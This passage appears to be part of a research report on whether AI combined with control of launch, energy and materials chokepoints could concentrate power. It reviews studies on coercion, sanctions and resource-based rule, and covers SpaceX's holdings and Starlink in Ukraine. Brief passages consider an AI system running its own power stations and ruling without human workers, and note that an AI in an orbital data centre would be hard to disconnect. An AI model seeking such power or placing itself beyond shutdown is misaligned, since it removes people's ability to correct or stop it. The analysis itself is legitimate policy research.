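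These cases are also not a random sample. Historians write about threats that cause a crisis, and a government that quietly gives in to a private warning may leave little trace. A different selection could support the opposite conclusion. For example, a few hundred Spaniards with steel, guns and horses overthrew the Aztec and Inca rulers in the sixteenth century, although they relied on thousands of local allies and on diseases they had brought by accident. Statistical studies of nuclear threats and sanctions avoid some of these problems by using many more cases.

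### What fast AI research would change

In all four cases, buyers or rivals needed years to develop a substitute. AI could shorten that time, though how much would depend on what caused the delay.

| Substitute | Time it took | Main cause of delay | What faster research could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years from Hiroshima to the first test | Mining uranium and building reactors | Little, because spies supplied the design |
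| Synthetic ammonia | 4 years from laboratory to factory, then over a decade to displace nitrate | Catalyst and reactor tests, then construction | Perhaps most of the catalyst search |
| Alternatives to OPEC oil | About 12 years | New oilfields, power stations and cars | Little |
| Dysprosium refined outside China | 14 years from Japan's first investments in 2011 | Mines, refineries and reluctant investors | Perhaps years, if it had found magnets that needed no dysprosium |

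Suppose a substitute takes two years of research and six years of construction. Making the research 100 times faster would cut the total from eight years to just over six. The buyer's position would not change greatly unless AI also sped up construction, as in an industrial explosion.

If it did, leverage could disappear quickly. In the earlier reactor fuel example, a buyer only three months from a substitute would refuse any demand that cost it more than 1.25 units. Cutoffs could then become less damaging but more frequent, because no supplier would expect its threat to keep its value.

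All this assumes that the buyer's AI is about as good as the seller's. If only the seller has AI that good, the older cases are a poor guide, because BASF, Chile and OPEC could not improve their products fast enough to stay ahead of rivals.

Some of the delay had commercial causes. Governments knew after 2010 that they depended on China for rare earths, but investors lost interest when prices fell, and the company that had reopened the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018 and 2019 tariffs which found that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, even for goods that other countries already made. Even if AI could quickly design a replacement magnet, a government would still have to pay for a factory that loses money whenever China lowers its prices.

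## Statistical studies of coercion and resource-based rule

Political scientists have collected data on hundreds of threats, sanctions and governments. Studies of nuclear threats and sanctions test whether more powerful states can make others comply. Studies of oil and irrigation test whether rulers who control a valuable resource can ignore their own people. The rulers in these data are all human, so the results apply more directly to people who hold power through obedient AI than to AI systems that hold power themselves.

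### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined just over 200 cases of attempted compellence, which means forcing another state to change what it is already doing rather than deterring it from starting something. In each case, between 1918 and 2001, one state made a demand of another and threatened military action. They counted a threat as successful if the target gave in without a serious fight. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After allowing for military strength and other differences, they concluded that nuclear weapons do not make such threats more likely to succeed.

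"Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" argues that a threat works best when the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because a nuclear attack would ruin a disputed province and expose the attacker to retaliation or worldwide condemnation. A technological lead might be better suited to coercion. A state whose robots could occupy a province with few losses would meet the first condition, and one that could stop selling reactor fuel at almost no cost would meet the second. The failure of nuclear threats is therefore weak evidence that threats based on these technologies would fail too.

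*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) examines only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and tests whether the side with the larger arsenal tended to win. The data are 52 observations from 20 crises, with each pair of opponents counted once from each side. States with the larger arsenal won about 54% of the time, and states with the smaller one about 19%.

Kroenig's explanation uses the theory of brinkmanship. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but each can raise the risk of one until the other backs down. In a simplified version, winning the dispute is worth V, backing down is worth nothing and a nuclear war costs C. A state that stands firm while the risk of war is p can expect to gain

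(1 − p)V − pC

It will stand firm as long as this is above zero, so the highest risk it will accept is

p* = V / (V + C)

Suppose the dispute is worth 10 to both sides. A state that would lose 90 in a war accepts a risk of war of up to 10%. Its opponent, which has fewer weapons and would lose 190, accepts only 5% and so backs down first. But if the dispute were worth 30 to the opponent, it would accept a risk of nearly 14% and outlast the stronger side. Superiority decides the outcome only when both sides value the dispute similarly.

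The formula also shows why a breakthrough in defence could matter more than extra warheads. A leader who could shoot down most incoming missiles, and so reduce the loss from a war from 90 to 10, would accept a 50% risk of war. No nuclear power has ever had a defence that good, so the historical data cannot show how opponents would respond to one.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice their designers made:

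| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Just over 200 military threats, 1918–2001 | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers |
| Who is compared | Nuclear-armed and other challengers | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| What counts as success | The target gives in to the demands | The state achieves its aims in the crisis |
| Success rates | 20% and 32% | 54% and 19% |

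How success is defined matters most. In Kroenig's data, a state can count as a winner if it ignores a rival's demands and keeps what it has, even if it threatened no one. A state can also count as a winner if its threats fail and it then recaptures an island by force. Both studies could therefore be right if nuclear superiority helps a state hold its ground but not extract concessions. Extracting concessions is the more relevant test for an operator who wants to rule other countries.

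Kroenig rejects this compromise. In a debate on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, he called the other study's results "nothing short of bizarre" because almost nothing in its main table, including ordinary military strength, predicted whether a threat would succeed. In ten of the 29 statistical models in its appendix, nuclear-armed challengers did significantly worse than others. He thought this showed that the study's list of threats was faulty. A reader replied that military strength had a significant effect in only one of the appendix's 69 models, which is a lack of evidence rather than proof that weakness helps.

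Selection could also produce such a pattern without any fault in the list. A target that expects to lose may give way before anyone makes a public threat, and a weak state may threaten only when it has a good chance. In this invented example, a strong state and a weak one each have 100 disputes:

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gives way before any threat | 60 | 10 |
| State makes a public threat | 40 | 25 |
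| Threat succeeds | 8 | 8 |
| Success rate of threats | 20% | 32% |
| Total disputes won | 68 | 18 |

The strong state appears worse at coercion, although it gets its way almost four times as often. Selection could also exaggerate the benefits of superiority, if states with larger arsenals mostly enter crises they expect to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection, and Kroenig agrees that it does not explain their result. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), however, Downes and Glaser argue that most studies fail to account properly for this kind of strategic behaviour, and that both sides have drawn conclusions their data do not support.

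Kroenig's result also rests on very few cases. His 52 observations are not all independent, because one side's victory usually means the other's defeat and several pairs come from the same crisis. Treating them as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 59 points for the 35-point gap. If they contained only as much information as 20 independent observations, the interval would be about −5 to 74 points, which includes no effect. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a re-analysis by Higgins, calls the finding "extremely unrobust" because it changes under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and modelling the data. The re-analysis gives more weight to whether a state's weapons could survive a first strike than to how many it has.

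More data may not settle the matter, since nuclear crises may not all work in the same way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies them by whether either side has a strong reason to strike first and whether leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship describes only some of these types. The average effect across all nuclear crises would then depend on which types were common in the sample. This may be why some studies have found no effect, others a limited effect, and others a substantial one.

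### How often do sanctions work?

Economic sanctions resemble the leverage that a monopoly on fuel or launches would provide more closely than nuclear threats do. The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called the case a success if the product was at least 9, which requires at least a 3 on both. By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 35%.

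The political scientist Robert Pape recounted the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his reasons, which account for the other 35 cases as follows:

| Pape's reason for rejecting the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect force settled the matter | 18 |
| The target never made the demanded concession | 8 |
| It was a trade dispute | 6 |
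| The outcome was unclear | 3 |

Pape counted five successes in 115 cases, a rate of about 4%. Over half of the disagreement concerns 18 cases that involved force. Accepting them would have raised his rate to 20%, but he wanted to know whether sanctions can replace war, so he excluded cases in which the target surrendered to an army. Elliott replied that sanctions often work together with force and deserve part of the credit. Pape restated his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

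An operator who controls a chokepoint but has no army is in the position Pape tested. An operator who also commands a strong military is closer to the cases Elliott wanted to include.

The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, published in 2007, covers 174 case studies. Its analysis divides them into 204 episodes and again finds an overall success rate of 34%, but the rate depends on the demand:

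| Goal of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of government or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |

Small demands are more likely to succeed, as in the reactor fuel example. Permanent dependence would be a larger demand on another country than most of these.

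Sanctions data have the same selection problem as the nuclear data, because a threat that works at once never becomes a sanction. Partly for this reason, researchers later built a database that also includes threats. Since most sanctioned countries could still buy from someone else, a monopolist's success rate might be much higher than any of these figures.

### Oil and democracy

An operator, or the government it works with, might not only gain leverage over foreigners but also become less dependent on its own population. Oil offers a partial test of this. A ruler who relies on taxes needs people to work and pay them, and so has a reason to listen to them. Oil fields need few workers, and much of the money can go straight to the government.

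Ross (2001) tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, allowing for income, religion and earlier scores. Oil exports on the scale of Nigeria's or Kuwait's in 1995 reduced the predicted score by about 1.5 points. Equal dependence on other minerals reduced it by about 2 points. Farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, because plantations usually need many more workers than oil wells.

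Ross found at least limited support for each of three explanations:

- Governments with oil money keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens demands for democracy.
- They can afford stronger security forces.
- Growth based on oil does not bring the social and cultural changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that tend to lead to democracy.

The main weakness is that most of his evidence comes from comparing different countries. Suppose an oil producer scores 2 and a country without oil scores 5, so oil appears to lower the score by 3 points. If the producer also scored 2 before it found oil, oil may have changed nothing. But if the other country also started at 2, oil may have prevented the producer from improving as much. Researchers need long histories of both countries to tell these possibilities apart.

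In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data on 168 countries, in some cases going back to 1800. They followed each country as its reliance on oil, gas and minerals rose and fell, and compared major producers with resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no sign that resources promote dictatorship in the long run. If anything, greater reliance went with slightly more democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also used data over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

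Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that data covering a long period can hide a recent change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil until governments took over the fields in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Ross and Andersen found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also raise the possibility that the effect may exist only in certain times and places. They point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly through natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

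Oil therefore seems most likely to protect a dictatorship that already exists, and only if the money reaches the ruler. The evidence does not support the broader claim that oil causes dictatorship. The income from an AI-designed reactor might instead go to a private company, as oil income did before the 1970s. The government would then depend less on its citizens' taxes only if it owned the company, took a large share of its profits or could seize it.

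### Irrigation and the control of water

The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in 1957 that ancient states which organised large irrigation works became despotic. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, tested whether such an effect persists today. They used climate and geography to identify places where farming depended on irrigation. Comparing countries with and without canals could have misled them, because a powerful ruler may have built the canals.

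One study found that countries whose farming depended on irrigation score about six points lower on a democracy scale than countries whose farming relied on rain. The scale runs from −10 to +10, and researchers often treat +6 as the lowest score for a democracy. A six-point fall from there would take a country to 0, a mixture of democracy and autocracy. The study found a similar pattern among regions within countries.

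Bentzen and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality. In a dry area, a few landowners could take control of the water and the land it irrigated, which gave them the wealth and power to resist democracy. In support of this, dependence on irrigation predicts unequal land ownership both in modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers described.

This effect is larger than the one Ross found for oil, even allowing for the different scales, but it built up over centuries, whereas his estimate covers five years. It is also harder to check, because a country's climate changes too little for researchers to compare the same place before and after it came to depend on irrigation. Something else common in dry places might have caused part of the difference.

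Irrigated farming also takes a lot of labour, so the landowners always needed workers. Their power came from controlling the water that farmers needed to grow crops. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of a few people controlling an essential resource than about the effects of their no longer needing anyone's work. Its closest counterpart would be a future economy in which one operator supplied the electricity for everyone's machines.

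### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument about oil to AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then to replace more senior employees. They argue that once AI can do nearly all work, governments and companies will earn their income from AI systems and lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil states neglect citizens whose work they do not need. Schools, wages and welfare could suffer, and people would have less power to object.

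In an earlier version of the essay, Drago compares AGI to coal and oil because only very rich actors could develop it and a few of them would control it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which Drago and Laine later reworked for their series, adds that AI would make existing powers more effective and harder to remove. The essay's definition of "capital" includes money, factories and data centres. A monopoly on energy or advanced materials would strengthen this effect, because its owner would control both the AI systems and what they need to run.

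The argument has several steps, and the statistical studies test only the middle of it:

| Step | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| AI replaces most human work | None |
| A few actors control the income | Irrigation shows that control of an essential resource can concentrate wealth |
| Rulers who do not need people's taxes give them less say | Some support from oil, but disputed |
| Rulers also stop investing in people | Not tested, because the studies measure democracy and not welfare |
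| People cannot force the rulers to change | No past case in which machines had replaced soldiers and workers |

Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free schooling and medical care, although neither is a democracy. This counts against the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which rulers spend nothing on people they do not need. But Gulf rulers still have reasons to be generous, because they need loyal soldiers and officials and have seen other monarchs fall. If machines replaced those soldiers and officials, Kuwait and Qatar would be less reassuring examples.

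Institutions matter too. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its voters decided how to use the money. This suggests that democracies could survive AI income if their citizens secured a claim to it early. However, Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its experience cannot show whether voters would keep control if their government no longer needed them for any of these.

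Even oil-rich rulers have depended on people. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and stopped most of the country's exports, which had paid for the shah's government. He left the country in January 1979. The following month his army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government he had left behind fell. The oil workers had great power although they were a small share of Iranians, and the army's decision not to defend the government settled the outcome.

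A statistical model can estimate what happens as a government's dependence on its people falls from high to moderate, because countries have varied over that range, but it cannot reliably predict what happens when dependence falls to zero. The effect might continue gradually, or rulers might hold back until they no longer feared a strike or a mutiny and then change abruptly. An AI system that ran its own power stations and factories would be even further from any case in the data. It would not need food, pay or a successor, and its opponents could not count on human guards to change sides.

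## Who controls launch, power and advanced materials today

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, is the only company that both leads the world in launch, power or advanced materials and builds frontier AI (models among the most capable available). Other AI companies mostly buy their launches, electricity and materials from others. People control all of these companies, and no AI system owns rockets or power stations.

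| Technology | Leading suppliers | Approximate position | Do they build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch | SpaceX | 81% of mass sent to orbit in 2025 | Yes |
| Satellite internet | SpaceX | 75% of all active satellites that can manoeuvre | Yes |
| Fusion power | None | No plant sells electricity yet | Some AI companies own shares in developers |
| Solar panels | Several Chinese firms | More than 80% of each main production stage | No |
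| Batteries | Several Chinese firms, led by CATL | More than 75% of battery cells | No |
| Superconducting tape | Firms in Japan, China, the United States and Europe | Several competing makers | No |

### How large SpaceX's share of launches is

Figures for SpaceX's share of space launch differ widely because sources measure different things. The company carries out five of every six American launches, according to a Georgetown University research centre quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025* reports that SpaceX made 165 of the world's 320 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, and that 123 of those 165 carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) reports that it launched 2,330 tonnes in 2025, compared with 537 for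 everyone else. SpaceX also flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main US national security programme, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

| What is counted | SpaceX | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American launches | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| World launch attempts, 2025 | 165 | 320 | 52% |
| World launch attempts without Starlink, 2025 | 42 | 197 | 21% |
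| Mass sent to orbit, 2025 | 2,330 tonnes | 2,867 tonnes | 81% |
| Larger US national security launches, 2025 | 11 | 12 | 92% |

SpaceX's share of mass is much higher than its share of launches because it put an average of 14 tonnes into orbit per launch, compared with 3.5 tonnes for everyone else. Sources differ on how many launches it made. Black Enterprise's *SpaceX’s Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026) gives 171 for 2025. Five test flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket, none of which reached orbit, may account for most of the difference.

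Two sources disagree about whether SpaceX is launching more mass in 2026 than in 2025, or less. The Russian-language article *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026) (“Anomaly in the Matrix”) credits SpaceX with nearly 2,000 of the 2,400 tonnes launched worldwide by mid-October, which implies about 2,500 tonnes over the full year. Kadoa counts only 1,683 tonnes for SpaceX by 14 November, which implies about 1,900.

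SpaceX's launches for outside customers give it more leverage than its Starlink launches do. It has 21% of the world's non-Starlink launches, or about 40% if China's roughly 90 launches in 2025 are excluded. The higher figure is more relevant to many customers because American export rules keep satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. A large Western customer would also find few other rockets with spare capacity.

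### The competitors

Blue Origin, owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, has the American rocket closest to challenging SpaceX for heavy payloads. The rocket, New Glenn, had flown three times when one exploded in May 2026 on its only launch pad. CNA's *Blue Origin pushes New Glenn rocket launch to January, sources say* gives January 2027 as the date for the next flight. Blue Origin had planned 12 flights in 2026, and Amazon had booked 24 flights in total for its internet satellites, according to Exame's *Blue Origin adia New Glenn para 2027* (2026). Amazon has also hired SpaceX, although the satellites will compete with SpaceX's Starlink.

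Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000 and has invested about $28 billion in it, but it did not reach orbit until 2025. Money alone evidently does not produce a substitute quickly, which supports treating heavy launch as a chokepoint for Western customers. Bezos also has interests in AI through Amazon, which builds its own models, and Project Prometheus, a company developing AI for engineering that he helped found in 2025.

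China is the only country with a launch industry that could match SpaceX's without American help. In December 2025 two Chinese rockets designed for reuse, the private company LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights, but both lost their boosters in recovery attempts. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015 and did so routinely by 2017. Even a Chinese success would do little to reduce Western governments' reliance on SpaceX, since few of them would let China launch their military satellites.

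### One owner for rockets and AI

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. xAI had acquired the social network X the year before. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Most of Musk's shares carry ten votes each, so in the prospectus for that sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards, which is enough to choose the whole board.

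Musk may soon control more factories. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which also makes batteries and robots, were in merger talks at the start of December 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, estimates that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the merged company if his special shares carry over. He now holds about 20% of the votes at Tesla.

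The businesses are closely linked financially. In 2025 the satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion. The accounts combine the companies as if they had already merged. AI accounted for 61% of capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus argues that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", by which it means chips, data centres and power.

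SpaceX built its lead in launch by landing and reusing rockets, years before it owned an AI company, so its lead is not evidence that AI can produce one. It does show that one person can control both a leading launch company and an AI company. If AI later widened that lead, it would be adding to an already strong position.

SpaceX's AI rivals can also be its customers. Google, which invested in SpaceX in 2015, rents 110,000 Nvidia chips from it for $920 million a month, and Musk says Google wants more (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). That is about $11 billion a year, equal to 59% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Ending the deal suddenly would hurt both companies, but Google has many data centres of its own, while SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips.

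### Starship and data centres in orbit

The next large change in launch capacity depends on Starship, which SpaceX designed to carry 100 tonnes and to have both stages reused. On 28 September 2026 it reached orbit for the first time and released working Starlink satellites, although an engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster stopped its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm and did not survive. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* notes that routine use also requires inspection, refurbishment and repeated launches, which one catch cannot demonstrate.

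SpaceX wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit to 1% or less of its historical average. NASA puts that average at $18,500 per kilogram, so the target is about $185 or less. The first Falcon 9 cost about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010. If SpaceX reached its target while others still used older rockets, it could charge far less than they do and still make large profits.

Musk's main use for so much capacity is AI. SpaceX has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres, as described by Jacobs, in *Elon Musk merges xAI into SpaceX with plans for space-based AI infrastructure*. Musk imagines launching a million tonnes of them a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne:

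1,000,000 tonnes × 100 kilowatts per tonne = 100 gigawatts

At 100 tonnes a flight, that would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. At the same ratio, everything SpaceX launched in 2025 would have provided only 233 megawatts, about a quarter of the power of the largest AI site on the ground. The prospectus says the first of these satellites could fly "as early as 2028".

SpaceX estimates that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on Earth. But satellites used as data centres would need shielding from radiation, would be hard to repair and would eventually have to leave orbit. According to Jacobs, many AI specialists doubt that they would be cheaper than data centres on the ground once these costs are included. In early 2026, Musk expected space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

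If he is right, every AI company that wanted the cheapest computing would need a very large number of launches, and SpaceX could favour its own models. Otherwise, rivals can keep building on land and would lose nothing if SpaceX refused to launch for them. Nobody could walk into an orbital data centre and disconnect it, so stopping an AI system there would depend on radio commands, control of the ground stations or a weapon that can reach orbit.

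### Starlink in Ukraine

The clearest case of a private operator affecting a war through technology it controls is Starlink in Ukraine. Russia disrupted another satellite network early in its 2022 invasion, according to Western officials, and Starlink filled the gap. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. Soldiers use them to send drone video and aim artillery in places without working phone networks.

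In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, reprinted in The Daily Asian Age, 2025). Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units had trouble hitting their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the order seems to have affected a battle but not the outcome of the campaign.

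SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written four months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The report's three sources are anonymous. One dated the shutdown to 30 September, while the other two recalled only that it was around then. The exact length of the outage is also unclear. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* relies on the same investigation, so it adds no independent confirmation. The three sources thought Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, and some senior American officials shared that fear.

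A better-known episode concerns Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there to be switched off before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted that his account was flawed. In both accounts, Musk decided whether Ukraine could use Starlink for the attack.

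SpaceX has also limited how customers may use Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service for offensive purposes such as drone attacks. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a register of approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had obtained through third parties. The company can therefore refuse individual terminals on a battlefield while the rest keep working, which is more precise targeting than oil exporters could achieve in 1973.

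A government could try to use this power too. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk called the report false.

Starlink meets the test for a chokepoint in the war in Ukraine because Ukraine's army needs it and the closest commercial substitute, Eutelsat's OneWeb, is much smaller, with about 650 satellites against Starlink's 9,600. Germany paid for some OneWeb terminals in Ukraine, but there were fewer than a thousand in early 2025. Musk's power over Ukraine still had limits. In October 2022 he publicly proposed peace terms that would have left Crimea with Russia, and Ukraine rejected them and kept its Starlink service.

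### AI companies as buyers of power

In energy, the dependence mostly runs the other way, because AI companies need more electricity than they can easily get. These are some of the nuclear contracts they had announced by early 2026:

| Buyer | Source | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Existing and planned fission plants, by 2035 | Up to 6,600 |
| Amazon | An existing fission plant in Pennsylvania | 1,920 |
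| Microsoft | A reactor due to restart at Three Mile Island | 835 |
| Google | Small fission reactors planned by Kairos Power | 500 |
| Google | A fusion plant planned by Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 200 |
| Microsoft | A fusion plant planned by Helion | 50 |

These contracts add up to about 10 gigawatts, or 2% of average American electricity output. Only 250 megawatts would come from fusion, and both fusion plants might be finished late or never work. A contract to buy electricity can leave less power for other customers and raise what they pay, but it does not let Microsoft or Meta cut anyone off.

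A stake in a reactor company could matter more if the company found a much better design. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and chaired it for years. He also chaired the fission company Oklo until April 2025. Google has invested in the fusion companies Commonwealth Fusion Systems and TAE, and Amazon has a stake in the fission company X-energy. Minority shareholders normally cannot tell a company whom to supply. Google's agreement with Commonwealth includes an option to buy power from later plants, which would give it early access without excluding other buyers.

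The largest AI sites now use as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. SpaceX says it was the first company to build a gigawatt-scale training cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the company's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026 and ranked it the largest AI data centre in operation. That is only 0.2% of average American electricity output. Companies have announced larger sites, including a Meta campus in Louisiana that could grow to five gigawatts.

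SpaceX's AI division brought in dozens of gas turbines around Memphis because it did not want to wait for grid power. With its own turbines, an operator can run without a power company, but it still depends on someone else's pipeline for gas. No AI company's energy holdings currently meet the test for a chokepoint.

### China's solar panels and batteries

China has a much stronger position in energy equipment. The International Energy Agency estimates that China's share of every main stage of solar panel production is more than 80%, and Chinese firms make nearly all of the thin silicon wafers that most panels need. China also makes more than three-quarters of the world's battery cells. The largest battery company, CATL, supplied about 38% of the batteries in electric vehicles in 2024. These solar and battery firms do not build frontier AI, but the Chinese government has power over both them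 and the country's AI companies.

A cutoff of Chinese solar panels and batteries would do less immediate harm than an oil embargo, because panels work for 25 years or more and batteries often last over ten. A country that lost its supplier could keep using the equipment it had but would struggle to add more. During an industrial explosion, when power supply has to double every few years, that limit could decide which economies grew. Other countries know how to make both products, but building enough factories would take years, and Chinese competitors could undercut them. In July 2025, China also began requiring licences to export some technology for making battery cathodes, which could delay those factories.

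Equipment is a more direct threat when its maker can control it remotely. Inverters convert a solar panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses, and most connect to the internet for updates. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, apparently during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the largest inverter makers, also produces AI chips and models. Governments can reduce the danger by blocking remote access to inverters, without replacing the panels.

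### Who makes superconducting tape

Fusion companies buy their superconducting tape from a small industry that includes Faraday Factory Japan and Fujikura in Japan, Shanghai Superconductor in China, SuperPower in the United States and THEVA in Germany. Japan's Furukawa Electric owns SuperPower. The main difficulty is getting enough tape. Commonwealth's planned demonstration reactor needs about 10,000 km, nearly 40 times as much as its 2021 test magnet, so a manufacturer that sold all its output to one customer could delay the others.

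China's control of rare earths adds little to this. The tape usually contains yttrium or a similar metal, but its superconducting layer is only about two-thousandths of a millimetre thick. A 10,000 km length of 4 mm-wide tape would contain about 70 kg of yttrium, which a company could easily store. Tape could become a temporary bottleneck, but it is not a chokepoint because it has several suppliers.

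### What governments can do to the owner

The US government has many legal powers over SpaceX. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, and the FCC controls its use of radio frequencies and will decide whether to approve the million satellites. But suspending SpaceX's launches would also ground the government's own astronauts and military satellites.

Musk and President Trump tested this mutual dependence in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, including about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but soon withdrew the threat. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed the contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

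Governments can create alternative suppliers over time by splitting their purchases. In April 2025 the US Space Force assigned 28 of 54 future launches to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and seven to Blue Origin. This costs more than always choosing the cheapest bidder, but it keeps other companies in business. It has not yet given the government much independence from SpaceX, since New Glenn, Blue Origin's rocket, is grounded and SpaceX still flew 11 of 12 launches in 2025.

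Antitrust law is slower. American law does not forbid a monopoly won by having a better product, so the government would have to prove that SpaceX had unfairly excluded competitors. The government's case against Google's search business took nearly five years from filing to a decision on remedies. Blocking a merger is quicker, which gives regulators an unusual opportunity if SpaceX and Tesla agree on a deal.

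In an emergency the government could go further. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers', and the Communications Act lets the president take control of communications facilities during a war. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, so a seizure without a clear legal basis might fail. The government would also need people who could run the rockets and satellites. Today it could keep the existing engineers, but if an operator had replaced them with AI, the government might not find anyone else who could run the machines.

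Other countries have fewer options because most of the company's factories and launch sites are in the United States. They can still refuse Starlink a licence or seize its money. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's bank accounts during a dispute with X. Starlink at first refused to block X in Brazil, but complied within days. Brazil could do without Starlink more easily than a country at war could. The European Union plans its own secure network of about 290 satellites, but does not expect full service until around 2030.

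## Experiments with AI in fusion, rocket and materials research

AI has not yet given any company or country a clear lead in fusion, rocket engines or advanced materials. It has made fusion experiments easier to control and sped up parts of materials research. The best-known software for designing rocket engines is not a learned model. Researchers have published much of this work, so rivals can use it.

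### Shaping plasma in Switzerland

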